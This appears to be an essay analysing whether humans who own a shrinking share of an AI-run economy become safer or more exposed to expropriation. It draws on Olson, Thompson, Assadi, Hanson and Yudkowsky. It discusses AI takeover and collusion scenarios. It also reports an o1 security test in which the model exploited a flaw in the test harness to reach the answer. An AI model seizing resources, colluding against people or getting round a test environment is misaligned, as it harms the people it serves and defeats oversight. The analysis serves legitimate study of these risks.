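# Does a shrinking relative stake make minority holdings safer or more vulnerable?

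## What shrinks, and when its size should matter

Weak parties often own things that a stronger party could take. A small shareholder owns part of a company that somebody else controls, and a small people may own land inside a large state. Economists, lawyers and historians have long studied what keeps such property safe. Writers on artificial intelligence have lately revived the narrower question of what happens as the weaker party's share of the whole shrinks, because many of them expect humans to own a dwindling part of a growing economy. Some argue that the owner becomes safer, since the property is no longer worth the trouble of taking. Others argue that the owner becomes more exposed, since the stronger party would still gain something by taking the property and a small owner is bad at defending itself. Still others think that smallness matters mainly because sparing a small owner requires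 little sacrifice, so even faint goodwill could be enough.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi estimates Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion and asks why the rest of America does not take it. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans but mainly out of self-interest, since a total seizure would wreck trust in property everywhere, and the economy with it. That ranking of motives is a judgement, because nobody has tested it and restraint out of affection looks much like restraint out of prudence.

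If the rest of the country grew a hundred times richer while Alaska stayed as it is, Alaska's trillion dollars would be trivial next to its neighbours' wealth. But it would still be a trillion dollars, and the neighbours could afford a far larger army. Whether Alaskans should feel safer depends on several different things that the word "small" covers.

### Shares of what, and how they fall

In this report, the holder is the weaker party, and the dominant agent is the party or coalition strong enough to take the holder's property. The holder's absolute stake, h, is the value of that property. Its relative stake is h/W, where W is the dominant agent's wealth. The two stakes can move in opposite directions. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay on wages under automation, gives the example of Italians, who collectively earn less than the rest of the world but have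 higher wages than they would if they were alone on the planet.

A share of wealth is also different from a share of the population or of armed strength. According to Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the poorer half of American households own 1% of publicly traded stock, while the richest 1% own 54%. Yet the poorer half have about half the votes. Trammell and Patel also distinguish the power that comes from being necessary for production from the power that comes from being sufficient for destruction, and point out that many people may have the power to destroy even when few are needed for production. A holder with a thousandth of the wealth might therefore have a majority of the votes, or the means to ruin everybody, and h/W would not measure either.

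A family's share of total wealth can shrink because the family has become poorer or because others have grown richer faster. In the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, nearly all income comes from investments, and the rich save more and earn better returns. A family that saved and invested in the ordinary way would grow richer every year while its share shrank. If a family instead spent its fortune, its heirs could rarely earn it back, because wages would no longer count for much.

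Losses also differ in kind. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops from peasants, which is outright seizure. In a forced sale the owner cannot refuse the price and loses whatever the property was worth above it. Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment, so it includes every outright seizure but only those forced sales where the price falls short. Dilution reduces a holder's share without seizing anything, because other holdings grow or somebody issues new claims. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and small investors mostly cannot buy into such firms. Their share of the whole can therefore fall without anyone deciding to take anything from them. When a controlling party issues the new claims to itself, dilution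 is much closer to seizure, and that party's motives matter again.

### When taking pays

If a self-interested agent loses nothing by taking holdings, it will take any holding worth more than zero, whatever the holder's size.

Now add a fixed cost F, which the agent pays for any seizure, large or small: drafting the decree, say, and sending the officials. Holdings worth less than F become safe. Add R, the cost of overcoming whatever resistance this particular holder puts up. Next comes the systemic risk q, the chance that the seizure costs the agent its own wealth, perhaps because other owners lose faith in property and stop investing. To an agent that values a gamble at its average payoff, a chance q of losing W is a cost of qW. Finally, the agent may have some wish to leave the holder alone, out of affection or principle or mere habit. Let V be the most it would pay to do so. The agent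 takes the holding only if

h > F + R + qW + V

In a forced sale the price joins the costs on the right. For a partial seizure, h is the part that the agent takes.

Owners can change the left-hand side as well as the right. In *The Rhino's Horn*, Allen (2002) studies assets so valuable that enforcing the owner's rights costs more than the rights are worth. Such an owner may do better to reduce the absolute stake, lowering the asset's gross value so that it is less worth taking, and keep what is left. Allen's examples include built-in obsolescence and penal colonies.

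Dividing the whole condition by W shows where relative size comes in:

h/W > F/W + R/W + q + V/W

The left side is now the relative stake. If W grows while h, F, R and V stay fixed, the relative stake falls, but three of the four terms on the right fall in the same proportion, while q stays constant. A shrinking relative stake therefore protects the holder only through costs that grow with the taker's wealth. Without such costs, W cancels, and the agent makes the same decision at $1,000bn as at $10bn.

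Suppose the dominant agent owns $1,000bn, the holder owns $1bn (a relative stake of 0.1%), and F is $10m, ignoring resistance and goodwill. If q is 0.2%, taking the property costs $2bn in expected losses plus the $10m, or $2.01bn, so the agent spares the holder. If q is 0.05%, the cost is $0.51bn and the agent takes the property. The decision changes when q is 0.099%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in judging systemic risk can reverse it. Growth in the agent's wealth can also reverse it. At a q of 0.05%, an agent with $2,000bn would face a cost of $1.01bn, slightly more than the property is worth, and would spare the holder.

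The table shows two ways the holder's relative stake can fall two-hundredfold. In one case the dominant agent grows, and in the other the holding itself shrinks.

| Case | h | W | h/W | Cost of taking if q = 0 | Cost of taking if q = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1bn | $1,000bn | 0.1% | $10m: taken | $510m: taken |
| Dominant agent grows | $1bn | $200,000bn | 0.0005% | $10m: taken | $100.01bn: spared |
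| Holding withers | $5m | $1,000bn | 0.0005% | $10m: spared | $510m: spared |

With no systemic risk, two holders with the same relative stake meet opposite fates. The withered holding has dropped below the fixed cost of taking it. The other holding is as tempting as it ever was. (The table keeps q the same as the victim gets smaller, which is a large assumption: other owners may feel less alarm when the victim hardly resembles them.)

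Like systemic risk, the cost of attention can grow with wealth. F is fixed with respect to the size of the holding, but part of it may be attention, which is worth more when the agent is rich. *Finland, Home of the $103,000 Speeding Ticket* includes the same observation about punishments that take up time, which cost a chief executive more than a janitor because the executive earns more per hour. It is less clear how far this applies to seizures, because an agent that can hire someone else to do the taking pays the going rate, however rich it is.

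Lawmakers can also deliberately tie penalties to wealth. Under day fines, which Dari-Mattiacci (2023) explains in an Amsterdam Law School article, an offender pays a certain number of days' income, so the penalty rises with the offender's means. In June 2023, the Finnish businessman Anders Wiklöf received a speeding fine of €121,000 (Bruce, 2023, *Finland Fines Driver $129,400 For Speeding 20 MPH Over The Limit*). A day fine for expropriation would have the same effect in the taking condition as qW.

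### Why diminishing marginal utility is not enough

Each extra dollar is worth less to its owner than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, so a very rich agent may hardly notice another billion. This does not by itself protect small holdings, because the money that the agent spends on seizing them is also worth less to it.

Diminishing returns are often modelled with an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. If the agent has $1,000bn, gaining $1bn adds about 0.001 to its utility, and spending $10m subtracts about 0.00001. At $10,000bn, both numbers are ten times smaller, but the $1bn is still a hundred times the cost, so the agent still takes it. More generally, if success is certain, any agent that prefers more wealth to less makes the same choice whenever h exceeds the costs, however flat its utility curve has become.

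Wealth can change how much a fixed cost deters. Dari-Mattiacci says that wealthy people may not be much bothered by a fixed speeding fine. The speeder pays money to save time, so the trade improves as money loses its value to him and time does not. This doesn't carry over to an agent that seizes a holding for its wealth, because what it spends and what it gains are both wealth. If it wants the holding for some other reason, such as to control a sacred site or humiliate a rival, then growing richer makes it more willing to pay for the seizure, and the holder is worse off.

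Diminishing marginal utility does matter when taking may fail. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that additional money quickly loses its value to them. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, a system that gave a rebellion a 50% chance of success would prefer a 51% chance of receiving about $394, however much it could gain by rebelling. This preference depends entirely on the risk of failure, and Forethought concedes that a system nearly certain of success would rebel anyway.

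How wealth affects this caution depends on what the agent stands to lose. An agent with logarithmic utility that owns $1bn would refuse a raid with an even chance of gaining $1bn or losing $900m, because a loss would leave it with a tenth of its fortune. If it owned $1,000bn, it would accept. The agent's growth has therefore removed a protection that the minority holder used to have. Forethought chose a different utility function, partly because it is the only kind under which an agent's attitude to such bets stays the same as the agent gets richer. It acknowledges that this makes the function a poor model of people.

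A risk that grows with the agent's wealth has the opposite effect. Suppose the seizure carries a 0.05% chance of destroying nine-tenths of the $1,000bn. An agent indifferent to risk would count that as a cost of $450m and seize the holding. For an agent with logarithmic utility, the same chance is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.15bn, which is more than the holding is worth, so it would not seize it. Diminishing marginal utility can therefore add to the protection that systemic risk gives, but not if q is zero.

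Great wealth may not bring satiety either. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* uses the term "contest goods" for goods, such as military equipment, that people value according to how much they have compared with others. If the biggest spender almost always wins, an extra unit of force can keep its value however much everyone already has. A dominant agent with rivals may therefore want the extra billion as badly as it did when it was poor.

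### The term each view relies on

The view that small holdings are not worth taking relies mostly on F, with support from q. For example, in one model in Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), people who fear theft produce only enough to live on, and a far stronger AI prefers ignoring them to robbing them. Thompson assumes this preference and justifies it by opportunity cost, since the energy, computing power and attention that a theft requires would earn more elsewhere. In the taking condition, this means h has fallen below F. The argument is strongest when the holding has become small in absolute terms, and much weaker for Alaska, which would still have its trillion dollars.

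People who think being small is no protection start from the left-hand side, where h is positive, and doubt that R will stay large enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky sets q and V to zero and calculates that an AI collecting the Sun's whole output would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income to leave the Earth its sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170bn is $77, and Arnault does not give strangers $77 just because he is rich.

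*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the resistance term formally. Its AI neither needs humans nor cares about them. The AI will accept terms that leave humans as well off as they were before AI only if the share of resources they need for that is smaller than the damage they can do, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce. As the AI grows more capable, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction. This can happen without any change in the humans' share of resources, so it is not an effect of relative size, though it may look like one. The AI could make more from that same share, so in the taking condition h has risen while R has stayed the same.

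The view that weak motives can decide the outcome when the price is low depends on V, and here diminishing marginal utility does help the holder. Suppose that sparing the holder is worth 0.002 units of utility to the logarithmic agent. With $100bn, the agent would pay about $200m to spare the holder, so it takes the $1bn holding. With $1,000bn, it would pay about $2bn, so it spares the holder. V has grown with W although the agent cares no more than before. If the agent does not care at all, V is zero at any wealth, which is Yudkowsky's point about Arnault.

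Mohseni agrees that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy humans, but argues that this gives an uncaring AI no reason to satisfy them. He also doubts that a little care would be enough. His AI values each further unit of resources as much as the last, so getting richer does not make it more willing to give resources up. How much weight it must give human welfare before it will provide for humans depends on the absolute amount of output it would forgo. If that output is nine times the resulting gain in human welfare, measured on a common scale, the AI must give human welfare at least nine-tenths of the weight in its decisions. The logarithmic agent differs because it values each further unit less as it gets richer.

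## The view that small holdings are not worth taking

People who expect a dominant agent to leave small holders alone give three reasons. The first is that a rich agent has more profitable things to do than rob the poor. The second is that a ruler who plans to stay in power earns more by taxing people than by taking everything they have. The third is that anyone who seizes property weakens the system that protects his own. Each reason covers a different kind of holder, and the reasons can conflict, since someone too poor to be worth robbing may also be too poor to be worth keeping in business.

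### Better uses for the effort

In the bleakest of Thompson's models, people produce too little to be worth robbing. The AI meets humans only once, so it has no future dealings to protect. The humans move first, and can produce either a large surplus of zinc, which stands in for whatever the AI wants, or just enough for their own use. The AI always steals any surplus because nobody can punish it. The humans are therefore safer producing only for subsistence.

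The humans may be able to do better than subsistence, because the AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet but can pay them in advance to make more. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Let β, between 0 and 1, be the value the AI puts on a gain in the second half of the game, compared with the same gain now. If trading is worth 40 to the AI and ignoring the humans is worth 10, the AI pays in advance whenever β is at least 0.25.

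The threat to stop work protects future output, but does much less to protect existing wealth. In the game, the humans can refuse to make zinc, but the AI cannot seize the mine, though a real taker could. If Alaskans threatened to stop work, their land and buildings would still be there to take.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, gives a historical version of the argument. Hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, he says, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Once people learned to farm well, output and populations grew, and rulers who lived on taxes became the usual form of government. Captives' earlier safety had depended on how little surplus each could produce relative to the work of guarding him, not on how rich the captors were.

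As an agent grows richer, it has better alternatives to seizing a small holding only if its opportunities keep pace with its capacity to pursue them. Seizure is worthwhile when the holding is worth more than the least valuable project the agent would have to drop, and a growing agent may run through its best projects. Suppose it has ten possible projects, worth $100m, $90m and so on down to $10m, and each needs one team. Seizing a $15m holding would also need one team. With five teams, the agent would have to drop a $60m project to seize the holding, so it leaves the holding alone. With ten teams, it would have to drop only the $10m project, so it takes the holding.

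An agent that doesn't want a holder's assets may still ruin him. Thompson concedes that an AI with no use for human resources could do people great harm as a by-product of its own projects. Following Ronald Coase's argument that polluters and their victims can bargain, he suggests that humans could pay the AI to stop. He also suggests that greater harm would give them more reason to find the money. But a small holder can offer no more than he has. If he owns $1m and the project that would flood his land earns $5m, he cannot afford to stop it.

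### Leaving people enough to keep producing

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and pocketed much of the money. Most of his subjects apparently still preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. Olson's explanation is that a passing bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, while one who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out gains if his victims have something to tax next year. He therefore takes only part of what they produce and protects the rest. Olson calls this an encompassing interest, because the ruler receives a share of whatever the society produces and loses when it produces less. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, likewise argue that a bandit leader who can hold territory does best to limit his own theft and supply public goods.

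Thompson applies the idea to an AI so strong that humans can neither punish it nor escape. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything. Let s be what it gets in each later year by doing the same, when people have lost much of their reason to produce. T is its yearly income from a tax low enough to keep them working. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

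δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is how much stealing would reduce its takings next year, discounted to today.

Suppose S is $100m, s is $10m and T is $40m. The AI taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth $400m and stealing is worth $190m. At 0.5, taxing is worth $80m and stealing is worth $110m, so the AI steals.

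Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could make powerful ones more rapacious. But an AI that could live forever might still expect a rival to displace it soon, and Olson points out that a ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Olson also knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property throughout.

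Thompson's condition doesn't include the taker's wealth W. The holder's size doesn't matter either, since dividing S, s and T by a thousand leaves the decision unchanged. The holder's size begins to matter once collection has a cost, which Thompson leaves out. In the table, each year of taxing or robbing costs $50,000, and δ is 0.9. The rentier, who lives entirely off what he owns, has an asset that yields $100,000 a year whoever owns it.

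| Holder | Takings in first year if the AI takes everything (S) | Takings in each later year (s) | Yearly tax (T) | What pays the AI best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large producer | $100m | $10m | $40m | Taxing |
| Small producer | $100,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Robbing once |
| Very small producer | $40,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 | Ignoring |
| Rentier | $100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | Seizing the asset |

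With these proportions, the AI taxes any producer from whom it could take more than $150,000 in the first year and ignores any from whom it could take less than $50,000. It raids those in between once and then leaves them alone. As a producer's output shrinks, he therefore becomes less safe before he becomes safer, because preserving him stops being worthwhile well before raiding him does.

The rentier is in the worst position. Thompson's condition protects producers because theft discourages work. If an asset yields the same whoever owns it, s is as large as S, the left-hand side of the condition is zero, and no amount of patience will make the AI settle for a tax. Patience may even hurt the rentier, since a patient taker puts a higher value on the asset's future income. In another of Thompson's models, zinc producers protect themselves by threatening to move their operations to a less greedy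 rival AI. A landlord cannot make that threat because he cannot move his land.

Thompson gives comparative advantage as a reason to expect humans to stay productive. Even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, it might earn more by using its computing power to design nanomachines and leaving the zinc to people. But this gives the AI a reason to keep people working only while their output is worth more to it than the land and energy they use.

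Relative size does matter in one way in Olson's theory. A ruling group should stop redistributing to itself when its last dollar of gain costs society the reciprocal of the group's share of national income. By Olson's reckoning, a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to stop only when each dollar gained costs society at least $100. For a majority that receives four-fifths of national income, the limit is $1.25, and for an agent with 99.9%, it would be about $1.001. As the holder's share falls and the agent's rises, the agent becomes less willing to take property in wasteful ways. This reluctance need not extend to simple transfers, since moving a rentier's shares into the agent's account may destroy nothing unless it frightens other owners.

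### Property that the taker needs too

The economist Robin Hanson argues for relying on other owners' interest in the law in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compares humans living among vastly more capable robots to a retiree choosing a country to live in. The retiree has few skills to sell, so he looks for low prices, people he likes and neighbours who will not rob him. He has little reason to ask whether they share his values. Hanson argues that humans should likewise worry less about giving robots the right values than about sharing a law that the robots also use "to keep the peace among themselves". In a vast, rich universe, he thinks, the humans' retirement income would then buy "a comfortable if not central place".

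The small size of the holdings plays only a modest part in this. A small share of a vast economy can pay for a comfortable life, but the share is safe because the robots need the same law for their own dealings. Hanson also notes that this protection could fail, since newcomers may be able to change the law. In a democracy, he says, natives might worry that many immigrants would vote to overturn it.

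*The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about an economy run by software copies of human brains, called ems, explains why ems might not change the law. He writes that people today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. He concedes that people today expect to retire, while ems do not expect to become human. But ems also retire, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways.

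The humans in Hanson's scenario are retired and idle, but they are not small holders. They originally owned everything from which the em economy grew, and in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson describes them as collectively rich and getting richer fast.

Hanson calls their safety a reasonable hope. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, objected on Econlib (2016) that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations. Hanson replied that he had offered no guarantee and could say little about what came after the em era, which might last a year or two. At Caplan's rate, the risk over two years would be about 64%.

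Caplan's compounding assumes every generation is equally likely to break the rule. A custom that had survived fifty generations might be harder to break than a new one. The risk could also grow, because one breach would make the next easier. In the 2026 interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan raised that possibility with Assadi, who found it somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another.

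Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes weaker assumptions about the AIs than Hanson does. In the future he describes, human labour is obsolete and people live entirely on income from what they own. His argument does not require the AIs to like people, trade with them or fear their weapons. He argues that a focal point restrains the AIs, a rule that each follows because it expects the others to follow it. "Everyone fears that if expropriation becomes normal, he may be next," he writes. He adds that expropriation would hurt even an AI with no such fear, because other agents would stop working and investing, leaving less for it to buy.

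The AIs must therefore have something to lose, so Assadi wants the law to let them earn wages and own assets. In the taking condition, an AI that owns nothing has no W exposed to the systemic risk q.

His main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik seizures of 1918 to 1921. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The First World War and the civil war surely caused some of that damage. A bigger problem is that the Bolsheviks took almost all the land and factories in the country. Their failure is good evidence of what happens when nobody's property is safe, but we can infer little from it about a government that robbed one small group and scrupulously respected everyone else's property.

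Filan makes a similar objection. He says that property rights let productive agents coordinate and give them a reason to invest, and that people who produce nothing could lose theirs without much harm to coordination or investment. Assadi answers that productive AIs would also expect to become obsolete one day, so the question becomes who the onlookers think would lose their property next.

How much protection a holding gets from being small depends on how the loss of confidence varies with the amount seized. Suppose that each dollar seized costs the taker k dollars of its own wealth through lost confidence, and that there are no other costs. Seizing a holding worth h dollars then gains the taker h and costs it kh, so whether the seizure is worthwhile depends only on k. If k is 0.6, every holding is worth taking, and if k is 1.4, none is.

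Small holders are safer than large ones only if the alarm that taking a holding causes among other owners shrinks more slowly than the holding itself, perhaps because owners react to the breach of the rule rather than to the amount taken. In that case, small holders are protected because the rule has no exceptions. If the AIs could agree on an exception that let them take from the smallest or least useful owners, and everyone else believed that it would go no further, small holders would be the least safe of all.

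### Where Assadi expects the argument to fail

Assadi says that his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule. He considers three rules that they might prefer. Under the first, a single superintelligent AI owns everything. Such an AI would have nobody to coordinate with and nobody who could hurt it if alarmed, so it would have no practical reason to leave anyone's property alone.

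For that to happen, one AI would probably have to pull far ahead of the rest very quickly. Assadi discusses a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, using a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, progress explodes if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that recent AI research has met that condition. But during an explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate all their own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%.

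AIs might also reserve property for those with superhuman skill at coordination. In Assadi's account, the function of property is to solve coordination problems, so AIs that could coordinate perfectly would have no use for it. He doubts that they will reach perfect coordination, because even fully rational parties hide information from one another and cannot always commit themselves to future actions.

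He also denies that a gap in skill is dangerous by itself. He points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, and the man is still safe from expropriation. But the man lives under a government stronger than Amazon, so his safety is little evidence of what would happen if the strongest party were the one tempted to take other people's property.

The remaining possibility is that AIs respect one another's property and nobody else's. Assadi sees no special reason for coalitions to divide humans from AIs, since many would include both. He thinks such a split becomes more likely if humans deny AIs rights, and notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres, as in Haiti in 1804. He also infers from colonial history that expropriation is more likely if humans suddenly encounter a powerful, sharply separate society of AIs. Some AIs might also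 have goals that no property system could restrain, such as hurting people for its own sake.

Assadi told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery would be around 5–10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributes much of the remaining risk to a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly outgrew the rest of the world economy and no longer depended on it. These numbers are rough personal judgements, but the scenario matters for small holders. If an economy has a thousand equal owners, seizing one owner's 0.1% could alarm the other 999, and their reaction could deter the seizure. A single agent that owned the other 99.9% would have no other owners to deter it.

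Assadi's argument is also mainly about total expropriation. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them, and he accepts that partial seizures have sometimes been economically rational. This gives small holders little reassurance, because a government that took everything from the owners of 0.1% of a country's wealth would ruin them in what was still only a partial seizure of the country's property.

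## The view that being small is no protection and weakens defence

Critics of this optimism argue that a rich agent still gains by taking a small holding, so its wealth gives it no reason to leave the holding alone. They also argue that a holder whose share shrinks loses votes, allies, usefulness and the ability to retaliate, so his property becomes easier to take. If only the first claim is true, a small relative stake makes no difference to the holder's safety, but if both are true, it makes him less safe.

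### A small gain is still a gain

The first claim rests on Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison between the Earth's sunlight and $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170bn. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), in which it would have to leave a gap for the Earth. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, and Yudkowsky, who is far poorer, could spend $77 on a Lego set. In both cases the purchase depends almost entirely on whether the buyer wants the item, and Arnault's greater wealth makes very little difference.

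Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they point out that keeping a pile of forty-one stones at home would cost almost nothing, yet hardly anybody does it. Most people don't feed sugar to the nearest anthill either. Random generosity would not help much, because there are an enormous number of cheap things to do. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on whatever came to mind, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases and would probably never buy any particular thing.

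Yudkowsky uses the Arnault analogy only to refute the inference that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is large, even if they care nothing for humans. He says this inference is common among people who want AI development to speed up. He is not claiming that Arnault has never done any good. The analogy also does not show that AIs will not care about people, which he argues elsewhere. He adds that an AI that did care would hardly need a large Solar System. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

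Yudkowsky sets every cost in the taking condition to zero. That is enough to refute the argument that wealth alone will restrain a taker, but it does not answer Olson's case of the tax-collecting bandit or Assadi's of the nervous property owners, who hold back because of those costs.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes a problem not counted in the $77. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth would orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap between them would not stay in line with the planet unaided. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. In the taking condition, F is what the AI gives up by seizing a holding, on the assumption that leaving the holding alone requires nothing. Here the AI would deprive the Earth of sunlight just by building collectors everywhere, and sparing the Earth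 would take extra resources, so F is negative.

Small holders do badly when sparing them costs money, because they are more expensive to spare in proportion to what they own. Suppose a company is flooding a valley for a reservoir and could spare a farmer by building a wall around his land. A square farm of 100 hectares needs 4,000 metres of wall, or 40 metres per hectare. A square farm of one hectare needs 400 metres, ten times as much per hectare.

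The relative stake also depends on when the AI decides. An AI would start out on the Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock into probes bound for other stars. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that holding back would delay it, and that distant galaxies are meanwhile moving beyond its reach. The Earth may be a negligible part of what an AI could eventually own, but it is most of what the AI can reach at the beginning, so the relative stake is not small if the AI decides then.

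The argument also assumes that somebody wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies to those who expect easygoing AIs that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a security test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, in which the program it had to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system and started a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence of a desire for unlimited resources. The point about the makers is stronger, because it requires only one AI in a long series to want unlimited resources. If the contented AIs had any reason to stop that one, though, it would still have to overcome them all.

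### Why profitable trade may not protect the holder

A common answer to Yudkowsky is that the AI would do better to trade with people than to rob them. It rests on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the theory of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

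Trade has saved Freedonia one hour. Suppose Freedonia could instead save three hours by driving out the Sylvanians and farming their fields itself. Trading would still be better for Freedonia than ignoring its neighbour, but taking the land would be better still. Yudkowsky thinks that Europeans faced a similar choice in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to them than the land. A taker would lose the profit from future trade by seizing the holding, so that profit belongs on the right-hand side of the taking condition. It protects the holder only if it and the taker's other losses from the seizure together exceed h.

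*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Yudkowsky words this carelessly, writing as though Ricardo's theory did not imply that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully and leaving Native Americans their land. The theory does imply that, but it does not rule out that they might have grown richer still by taking the land, because it applies to parties that can refuse to trade and live on what they have. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have had reason to put the Portuguese to work at what they did relatively well, but how they lived would have depended on what he wanted. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds, and the correction supports it better, because Ricardo's theory assumes that each side's property is secure and therefore cannot prove it.

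*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the same distinction: a holder who already has guarantees can expect the AI to trade with him, but being a possible trading partner gives no extra security to a holder without them. It also offers a reason why strong countries seldom seize weaker ones. Most of a modern country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. In the taking condition, h is what the property is worth to the taker after the seizure. For a country full of engineers, that may be far less than it was worth before, whereas sunlight and ore keep their full value.

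Even if nobody robs a small holder, his work may stop supporting him. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theory of comparative advantage shows how to divide tasks to get the most total output, but does not promise that anyone's pay will cover his needs. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them. The economist Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage could preserve human jobs, but he makes an exception for cases where people and AIs need the same scarce resource. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* discusses his example of energy. If AIs bid up the price of the energy used to grow food, a worker could go hungry.

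### Wealth without the means to defend it

The second claim concerns the holder's resistance, R, and the people who might take his side. Caplan, who calculated how the risk builds up over em generations, makes a version of this claim on Econlib. In Hanson's scenario, humans are rich and idle, and ems vastly outnumber them. Caplan thinks ems with human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans they met. He thinks the danger would then grow, because within a few em generations the ems would have a separate identity and separate social networks, the conditions in which genocides happen. He limits the objection to human-like ems, and expects people to stay in charge of politics and business if AIs turn out to be psychologically like robots.

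In Caplan's scenario, humans are in danger while holding a very large share of wealth. They own far more than they can defend, which makes them worth attacking. If their share fell from 90% to 1% because the em economy had outgrown them, they would be no fewer and no less useful than before. The objection therefore shows that a large share of wealth is not enough to keep its owner safe, but not that losing the share increases the danger.

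In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice also make the important decisions, by running across a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the power, although they do not claim to know when or how. Mice are an extreme case, because they have no idea that they own anything. A human rentier knows what he owns and can hire lawyers and guards, so he is in a better position as long as they stay loyal.

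Owners rely on allies such as guards and lawyers to protect their property, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would find such allies among AIs. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds before making a deal, or together build a third AI that both trust. Humans could not join in because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. A human owner can still offer to pay an AI for protection, but an AI that accepts has to consider whether it would do better to side with the other AIs and divide the property.

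To connect this with a shrinking share, the critics need to explain why people would lose their wealth and their means of defence together. The most plausible reason is that they stop being useful. Someone whose work is no longer worth much stops earning, so his share falls, and his threat to stop working also becomes empty. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the early example of chess, where a human with an AI's help plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Once that is true of most work, a strike does the other side no harm. This affects people who live by working much more than people who already live on their investments, who had no strike to threaten.

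Votes are harder to fit into the argument, since the poorer half of American households have about half the votes and hardly any of the stock. The critics answer that governments also depend on ordinary people for labour, soldiers and much of their tax revenue, and would be in serious trouble without their cooperation. If machines supplied all three, elections might continue for a while with nothing to make a government respect the results. The critics add that it is hard to find a group that kept its political power after losing all its economic power. That is suggestive, but no country has yet run without human workers, and groups that lost their economic power usually suffered other misfortunes at the same time.

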